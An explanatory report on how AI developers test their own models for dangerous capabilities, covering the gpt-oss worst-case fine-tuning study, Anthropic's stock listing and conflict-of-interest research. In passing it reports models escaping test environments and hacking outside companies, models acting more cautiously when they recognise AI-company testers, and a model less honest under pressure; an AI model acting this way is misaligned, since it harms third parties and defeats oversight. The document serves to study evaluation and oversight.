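# When AI Developers Assess Their Own Models: The Conflict of Interest and When Self-Assessment Can Be Trusted

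## How AI developers test their own models, and why their interests matter

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models. Each developer decides when its own model is ready for the public, based mostly on tests that its own staff run, which is called self-assessment. The tests that matter most are dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could give serious help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers make their money by releasing models, so the people who grade these tests work for a company that gains when the model passes.

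### From training to release

Anthropic developed Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, in the usual way. While a model trains, engineers save copies of it, called snapshots. They also prepare a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers can't measure how much a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them. Anthropic sold the finished model to everyone as Fable 5.1, with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and to vetted organizations as Mythos 5.1, with looser filters. It kept this arrangement for the successor it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

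A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, which is more than 200 pages long, Anthropic states that it ran most of the tests in-house. For biology, experts used the helpful-only version to plan a catastrophic attack and scored its help from 0 to 4. Software graded the model on long virology tasks. In another exercise, biologists working with AI specialists had 16 hours to devise a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Outside firms built some of the tests and supplied some of the people.

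METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked Anthropic's conclusion about how far Mythos 5.1 could do the work of AI researchers. METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic did not pay METR, and it could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. In the system card, Anthropic cited METR's findings as consistent with its own, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the two assessments shared so much of their evidence. METR (2026) tested the 5.2 model under the same payment and editorial terms.

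Staff then compare the results with the company's safety framework, its written policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A threshold is the level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. "Critical" capabilities require safeguards even while the model is still in development. Under Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company also publishes a periodic risk report that covers all its models at once and presents the company's argument about how likely they are to cause catastrophic harm.

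At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) points out that OpenAI's directors must, on paper, disregard stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, and that the committee "supposedly" can halt a release. Seven outside reviewers, who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), urged OpenAI to end the leadership's power to override the advisory group. They could not establish which internal body, if any, can stop a launch at Google DeepMind against the executives' wishes.

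These rules are still in force. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains its foundation, alongside a new document for regulators in California and the European Union. In August, the company applied the framework to a model for which it could not rule out "Critical" ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### Where interest can enter

A developer's interest can affect the outcome when staff choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model, or interpret the results. Mythos 5.1 offers an example of each, none of which is evidence of bad faith.

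Anthropic sometimes skips its most laborious tests, such as trials of how much a model helps real people, for models that do not advance the frontier. It also intends to retire a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a high score means the fragments would yield a working virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, so retiring the test would hardly hide an alarming score. Both choices look sensible, but the developer makes them itself, and the system card does not list the tests that were not run.

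Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Testers can remove refusals, give the model more time to reason, connect it to search engines and other software, or retrain it for the task. OpenAI's policy is to test at the highest settings, using a version that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available, and to treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers could always do more, but each further week costs money and delays the launch. Anthropic found that even its helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

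The developer then has to interpret the results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had marked as notable, and 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. The biology experts rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4. In the crop-disease exercise, the graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model stays below its higher biological threshold, which a model crosses when it can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch, and added that some of these weaknesses may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version that the experts had used. Someone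 else could have interpreted the same results as a near miss. To its credit, Anthropic admitted some uncertainty and applied tighter biology safeguards anyway. OpenAI has similar room for interpretation, since its framework leaves the finding that a model has crossed a threshold to "holistic judgment".

Such choices can skew an assessment in two ways. A company may distort it on purpose, by testing at weak settings in order to pass or by suppressing a bad result. Or its staff may judge sincerely but look harder for flaws in a result that would delay the launch than in one that would not. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored in the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to measure strong models and its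 targets were simulated people. Those are real defects, but outsiders cannot know whether anyone would have objected to the simulated targets if the score had been comfortably low.

Pay can bias the judgment of someone who is trying to be fair. In December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI offered $550,000 a year plus equity to the person who would run its capability tests and set its risk thresholds. Penalties deter lying, but they do little about unintentional bias, because the assessor believes the verdict and the bias shows up only as a pattern across many verdicts.

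### The principal-agent problem

Economists have a standard model for this kind of arrangement. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task and some decision-making power to another, the agent, whose interests differ. In their central example, a manager who owns an entire company sells part of it. The manager then pays only a fraction of the cost of office luxuries, and so buys more of them. With AI, the public is the principal and the developer is the agent. The model fits only loosely, since the public never hired the developers and delegates mostly by leaving the testing to them.

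As the agent, the developer has two advantages over the public. The first is hidden information, since the developer knows the test results and the model's quirks, while the public knows only what the developer publishes. The second is hidden action, since the public cannot observe how much effort went into the tests. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that when a principal sees only the outcome, which depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck, any further signal that gives information about effort allows a better contract. When catastrophes are rare, the outcome alone is a very poor signal. If careless testing ends in disaster one time in twenty, a careless developer will have the same clean record as a careful one the other nineteen times.

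A small example with invented numbers shows how a firm's interests can differ from society's. Suppose releasing a model is worth 1 to the firm and 1 to society. The model has a 5% chance of causing harm, and the damage would be 50, of which the firm would bear a tenth. The firm's expected loss is 0.05 × 50 × 0.1 = 0.25, well below its gain of 1, so it releases the model. Society's expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which exceeds its gain of 1, and even the total gain of 2 if the firm's is included, so society would hold the model back. The firm would release the model without malice or any mistake about the risk, because it bears so little of the damage.

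The firm's share of the harm decides how much danger it will accept:

| Firm's share of the harm | Firm's expected loss at a 5% chance of harm | Firm releases if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 25% | 0.63 | 8% |
| 40% | 1.00 | 5% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 4% |
| 100% | 2.50 | 2% |

The last row shows society's limit. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm would release any model with a chance of harm between 2% and 20%, but society would not. Above 20%, neither would release it.

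The same arithmetic shows why a firm that counts only its own gains will test too little. Suppose the 5% chance of harm comes from a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it does harm half the time, and that a thorough test would reveal whether it is dangerous. Without the test, the firm releases the model and expects to net 0.75. With the test, it releases the model only if it is safe, which happens nine times in ten, and expects 0.9. The test is therefore worth 0.15 to the firm. For society, the test turns an expected loss of 1.5 into an expected gain of 0.9, so it is worth 2.4, sixteen times as much.

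Several things increase what the firm stands to lose from an accident. If courts held it liable for half the damage, it would expect to lose 1.25 and would hold the model back. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the harm may exceed that. The firm's reputation could also suffer. If an accident would drive away customers worth 15, the firm would stand to lose 20 instead of 5, and a 5% chance of losing 20 exactly cancels the gain from release. A developer that expects to launch many more models also risks losing the profit on all of them if the public or a regulator stops trusting it.

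Reputation and repeated dealings keep developers in check only if outsiders find out about failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed the intrusion. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that reports its failures can suffer more damage to its reputation than one that keeps quiet.

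Competition weakens these restraints further. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold, and some cited what competitors might do. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel shares that concern. The reviewers' grades may reflect this, but the changes to the pledges are on the record.

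### Two positions

Defenders of self-assessment argue that developers know their models best. A developer has every snapshot, the training data, the version without safeguards and the engineers who built the model, while METR had ten days. Before a model is released, only its developer can freely retrain it to see the worst it could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing that model for anyone to download. Freedman and Hadfield, who want the system changed, concede that most expertise on frontier AI safety sits inside the companies. Developers also publish unflattering findings. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models, and it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". An outsider with less access might have missed both. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California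 Report on Frontier AI Policy*, draw on the history of consumer products and energy to recommend that lawmakers build on the companies' expertise, provided that someone independent can verify the claims.

The opposing view is that nobody should grade their own work, however well they know it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to the checkered record of self-assessment in other industries. They add that people who see only public documents cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses confidential information. Freedman and Hadfield observe that Boeing is not the only one to decide whether its planes may fly. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organizations to verify the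 companies' safety work, and they expect expertise to move out of the companies once there is a market for it. Outside verification is still limited, however. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

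## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss: what only a developer can do

The claim that developers know their models best is easiest to judge when a developer has used that knowledge. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of language models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and retrain it. OpenAI cannot take the models back or add safeguards later, and an attacker can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. So before publishing, OpenAI retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result.

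*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could make it do.

### Training the model to be dangerous

The team imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To play this attacker, the team used the system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward.

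The team began by rewarding the model for answering harmful requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer questions from public datasets, OpenAI's own collections and outside specialists. Early trials had shown that gpt-oss trailed human experts most in spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team generated extra practice on that. For cybersecurity, the model practiced on 264 puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately weak software to find a hidden string of text. The team kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and blocked websites that carry solutions. They left out a third area in OpenAI's safety framework, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from "High" there and extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

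OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, which it had already placed below "High", and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. If the retrained model still trailed o3, gpt-oss should also fall below "High". If it did little better than models that attackers could already download, publishing gpt-oss would add little danger.

### What the tests found

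Wallace and colleagues report these biology scores, in percent. The expert figure for the two laboratory tests is a score that only about the top fifth of human experts reach.

| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss after | Best of the three Chinese models | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20 | 0 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| Mistakes in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 |
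| Mistakes in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 |

The zero in the top row reflects refusals, since the same model scored 62.5 once the team had trained the refusals away. In the laboratory tests, where the model had lacked the skill, all the extra training added less than three points. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, also tested the retrained model and found that on average it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

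The model also took a multiple-choice test of the practical knowledge that biologists pick up on the job. The training raised its score from 68% to about 76%, within roughly a point of o3. How reassuring this is depends on whether the model is compared with individual experts or with the answers experts chose most often. Most individual experts score below 63%, according to OpenAI's model card (the equivalent of a system card for open models), while the most common expert answers score 80%. Every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, and none beat 80%.

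The cybersecurity training improved the model very little. On the professional puzzles, the retrained model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network unaided. The team tried other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four points. They estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them, and that many attempts would be hard to hide on a live system. Most failures came from problems unrelated to hacking skill, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping promising approaches too early.

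OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model was below "High" in both fields. Wallace and colleagues wrote that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. They say these results contributed to the decision to publish.

The team did not retrain the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so it probably underrated them and overstated what gpt-oss would add, which makes this conclusion safer. The standard is more worrying, because if each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already released, open models can pass any danger threshold in a series of small steps, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn. When OpenAI began the assessment, the best open model was DeepSeek's, which the retrained gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests.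 Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI relied on them to show that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. OpenAI would have had a harder time making that argument if it had launched gpt-oss slightly earlier.

Scores also don't reflect how many people will use a model. Kimi K2 Thinking, a later Chinese model, pushed the open-weight frontier forward. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it had fewer than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss did on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Most people who download a model mean no harm, but a popular model has more guides and software, which also help attackers.

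### Which advantages an outsider could share

OpenAI drew on advantages that no outsider had at the time, though it could have shared most of them.

Early access and versions without safeguards are the easiest to share. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave outside testers early snapshots of GPT-5, and that those working on biology and cybersecurity tested it both with and without safeguards. Some testers could also read the reasoning the model produced before answering. TechInformed reports that government testers of Kimi K3, a 2026 Chinese model, compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were switched off.

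Computing power can be bought. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Retraining it costs far less than starting over, but the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker is still more than most nonprofits can afford. A government or foundation could pay for it, or the developer could lend the chips.

Training infrastructure is harder to share, because much of its value lies in the engineers who know how to run it. OpenAI argues that few organizations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure or expertise for such an experiment, so it asked outsiders to review its method instead of repeating the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, makes a similar point in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*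 He says that without access to people, a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. OpenAI could let outsiders run experiments on its own system, but they would need help from its engineers. Evaluators who work inside the companies may come closer to having that help.

Because OpenAI knew what gpt-oss was trained on, it could run a check that outsiders could not have designed. While building gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology sources. To estimate how much an attacker could gain by putting biology back in, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on the full amount of text from the sources that were halved. The two did about equally well on biology, which suggests the attacker would gain little. OpenAI could describe its data to outsiders under a confidentiality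 agreement, as it did for the data used in the dangerous retraining. It is much less likely to hand over everything a model was trained on, which is among its most valuable secrets.

The best reason to keep such work inside the company is to keep hazardous information secret. OpenAI kept the retrained models to itself and published only an outline of the method. Contracts and security rules can bind outsiders too, but each additional holder of a dangerous model could leak it. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured environment in outside cybersecurity tests had let its models reach the public internet. Keeping the work in-house doesn't guarantee security either, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

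### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the expert Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and records of tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had already retrained in the same way. They also had an hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) describes a deliberately narrow task. Its recommendations had to be ones that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider richer actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the result.

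The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. METR submitted 17 of the 22. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out 8 of those 17, while OpenAI counts 9. The difference is probably an urgent request that METR considers only partly met.

Some of the changes were substantial, which shows that outsiders can find real weaknesses in an experiment they have never run. METR had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, the test of mistakes in published procedures. An earlier version had overstated the models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. OpenAI also added the extra practice on flawed procedures, built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that were not online, and reported how often a model refused separately from how often it failed.

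OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the models make several attempts in every test and keep the best, but OpenAI expected little from this. The second was to calculate how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused these test questions. The third was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same signal.

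The dispute over ProtocolQA matters because OpenAI's verdict on gpt-oss depends on its earlier verdict on o3. METR notes that in OpenAI's earlier testing, o3 had beaten the expert mark on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Without that test, OpenAI would have had little evidence that o3 was below "High". TroubleshootingBench then gave OpenAI a second test that o3 failed, but OpenAI's own staff had built it. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent, which it released only weeks before gpt-oss, as "High", so the threshold can't have been far above o3's capabilities.

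The request that METR considers only partly met was for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had fixed thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had set them. METR had also written a passage comparing the published paper with the earlier draft on this point. OpenAI, which had the right to approve the text, asked METR to remove the passage because OpenAI's drafts are confidential. METR did so, and says its conclusions did not change.

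### Tests of the published model

Once the weights were public, anyone could test them. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included gpt-oss in a comparison of American and DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks, which NIST published in September 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, when testers used publicly known tricks to get around the models' refusals, the American models complied with 5 to 12% of harmful requests, compared with 95 to 100% for the DeepSeek models.

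This is good news about the version that OpenAI released, but Wallace and colleagues set out to study how dangerous the model could become after retraining. OpenAI also ran a public contest, which Infosecurity Magazine covered, to find new safety problems in gpt-oss. No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the dangerous retraining, even though the weights have been available since August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, so academic readers have been able to examine the method. But the numbers still come almost entirely from OpenAI.

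### Ability is not effort

A developer may be the only one able to run a thorough test and still not run it. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argues that companies often do too little to draw out their models' full capabilities in testing, and that they don't explain why high scores are compatible with safety.

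The post compares the results that different testers elicited from the same models. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already elicited 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Meta reported weak results on a set of cybersecurity tests, and other researchers raised the score on one part from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. Google DeepMind raised its own score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts.

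Stein-Perlman admits picking these examples because they are bad, since companies publish too little for a systematic check. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, although Meta's tests had not shown that. Even so, gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance, and they show how much a score depends on who runs the test.

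The gpt-oss study addresses much of this complaint. The team removed refusals, gave the model tools, trained it on its weakest skill, tried several other methods and let outsiders suggest more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small, their supporting software was basic, and they did not put back the biology material that had been filtered out of the model's training data. A patient attacker might get further. But the retrained model scored 28% on ProtocolQA, against 54% for experts, and a modest improvement in elicitation would not have closed that gap.

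Stein-Perlman's complaint about explanations holds up better. In 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create biological threats, though o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests. OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 was not already able to do this, or what result would change that judgment. Stein-Perlman finds similar gaps at Google DeepMind, which gave no human scores for comparison, and at Anthropic, which published thresholds for many tests without saying what most of them meant. A thorough experiment on gpt-oss could not solve this problem, because OpenAI compared the model with o3 and had never properly explained its judgment of o3.

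One commenter on the post defended the companies' high bar, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember things over a long project or learn as it goes, so a model can match experts on them and still be much less useful in a laboratory. This was a reasonable point in 2025, but it is weaker now that models such as Claude Mythos 5.1 do well on long virology tasks. The commenter also thought Anthropic should explain its reasoning better.

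Removing refusals does not solve a newer problem with elicitation. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. Krywko reports that with employees of AI companies, the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned longer and more critically. The effects were small on average, but these employees are the people who run a developer's own tests. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behavior harder for testers to detect.

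For closed models, weak elicitation matters less than it did, because companies increasingly rely on safeguards instead of low scores. Stein-Perlman pointed out this change in August 2025 in a follow-up titled "AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing". Developers of open-weight models can't do the same. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, CAISI notes that users who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however strong they are (CAISI). The case for publishing an open model therefore still depends on showing that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, so weak elicitation matters most for open models.

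The standard of "no worse than what is already out there" has also become easier to meet. In a comparison by CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity in June. A developer that now copies OpenAI's comparison will measure its model against much more capable rivals than OpenAI did, and can pass with a more dangerous model.

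METR has suggested a remedy for the unexplained verdicts that requires no extra computing power. Developers would regularly update concrete thresholds and show them to the public, or at least to outside reviewers, before running the tests they apply to. OpenAI says it already had such thresholds for biology when it tested gpt-oss, but it did not show them to METR, even though METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

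## Anthropic's stock market listing: what shares and mission do to judgment

Publishing thresholds in advance would leave a developer's staff less room to lean toward the verdict they prefer. How strongly they prefer it depends partly on what they own. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and its filings show how large a financial stake its staff have in the company. The people who judge whether its models are safe to release now hold publicly traded stock whose value depends on the company continuing to release better models.

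### Who owns the shares

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and fell to $87.64 by November 23 (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Estimates of the company's value at the first day's close range from $1.27 trillion (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, 2026) to $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The higher figure seems to include stock options and other shares that Anthropic has promised, many to its staff, but not yet issued.

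Insiders sold very little in the offering. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, the company sold about 956 million of the shares. Existing holders sold the other 24 million or so, worth about $2 billion, and kept the rest of their shares.

Cameron reports from the filings that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the total at $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, or about $44 million each, though the earliest staff raise that average considerably. By one outside estimate, nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and 600 hold more than $100 million.

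At the offer price, a 10% fall in the shares would cost the average employee about $4.5 million. Nobody knows how far the price would fall if Anthropic held back a model, but investors would probably notice. *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* (Straight Arrow News) suggests that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it had made the right decision. Anthropic also needs the income. Ortutay reports that its deals for computing power and infrastructure commit it to $900 billion of spending over several years, with $70 billion of that due within a year.

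### When staff can sell

A lock-up is an agreement that bars existing holders from selling for a set time after a listing. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, which MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes from the prospectus:

| Date | Additional shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
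| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

The first batch of shares belonged to current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders. Outside investors own part of the later batches. Most holders face selling restrictions for up to 180 days, and many employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring. The founders face restrictions for up to 365 days, though they can sell some shares after about 180.

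These dates give staff a reason to care about the share price at particular moments. An employee who plans to sell in February loses money if Anthropic delays a model in January, but much less if the delay comes in March. The listing also gives worried employees a new way to avoid this conflict. Once the lock-up ends, a safety researcher can sell every share and judge the next model with no direct stake in its success. Insider-trading law limits this option, because staff generally may not sell based on important information that the public lacks. A tester who has just found something alarming may therefore have to keep the shares until the company announces it.

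OpenAI does not plan to list until next year, so its staff have depended on share sales that the company arranges. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. The company decides when these sales happen and who can take part, which gives it power over former employees.

OpenAI once used its power over equity to keep former staff quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or risk losing vested equity, meaning stock they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign and said the equity at risk was about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity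 and that the clause should not have been in the documents. The company then released former staff from the promise. Such a clause doesn't necessarily change what anyone believes about a model's safety, but it distorts what the public hears by silencing only the former employees who are critical.

### Pledges to give the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their stock to philanthropy, which would be worth about $112 billion at the offer price. In the filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. About half of the staff have joined a donation program, under which Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges and one for every share that a newer employee pledges. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into its own charitable fund.

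Giving money away weakens the motive of personal gain. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion and would probably have little use for another billion. But donors also want the share price to rise, since that means more money for their causes. For a long-serving employee in the matching program, each extra dollar in the price of a pledged share sends four dollars to charity. Anthropic's board may also give its fund another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. An employee who would be ashamed to approve a risky model for a bigger house might not notice being influenced by the prospect of a bigger donation.

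### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company that sells stock to the public must describe the risks to its business. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people at the company share this concern. It adds that its models do a growing share of its safety research and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It also warns that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", which implies that its future reassurances may deserve less trust than its present ones.

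It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, so insurance would not make up for the limits on what the company could pay.

These statements are more candid than most companies' filings, but they are weak evidence that the listing did not affect Anthropic's judgment. Listing a risk helps protect a company from investors who later sue over it, so the warnings are less of a sacrifice than they seem. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who follows the company closely, found the document less candid. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a company that mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger "quite a lot", and plays down how much it would pay for safety. Still, Anthropic released alarming news before the sale, declaring nine days before trading began that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

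### Experiments on judgment and interest

Nobody appears to have measured how owning stock affects anyone's judgment about AI safety. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people had to judge something accurately while they had a side.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments they ran with colleagues. Pairs of students read the same file about a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus if the guess was close. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher than those playing the driver.

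In a second version, some students learned their role before reading the file, and others only after. Among those who knew their role first, the two sides' guesses differed by $18,555, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned it afterward, the guesses differed by $6,936, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Knowing one's side seems to change how one reads the evidence, so much of the bias is already present by the time anyone asks for an honest opinion.

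The bias also appeared outside the laboratory. The researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. Salaries in the districts the unions listed averaged $711 more than in those the boards listed. Developers make a similar choice when they decide which rival models or human experts to compare their own model with.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five difficult cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a case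 per auditor across the five cases, so no auditor could have spotted it in their own work.

The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Imagining a different client still changed their answers.

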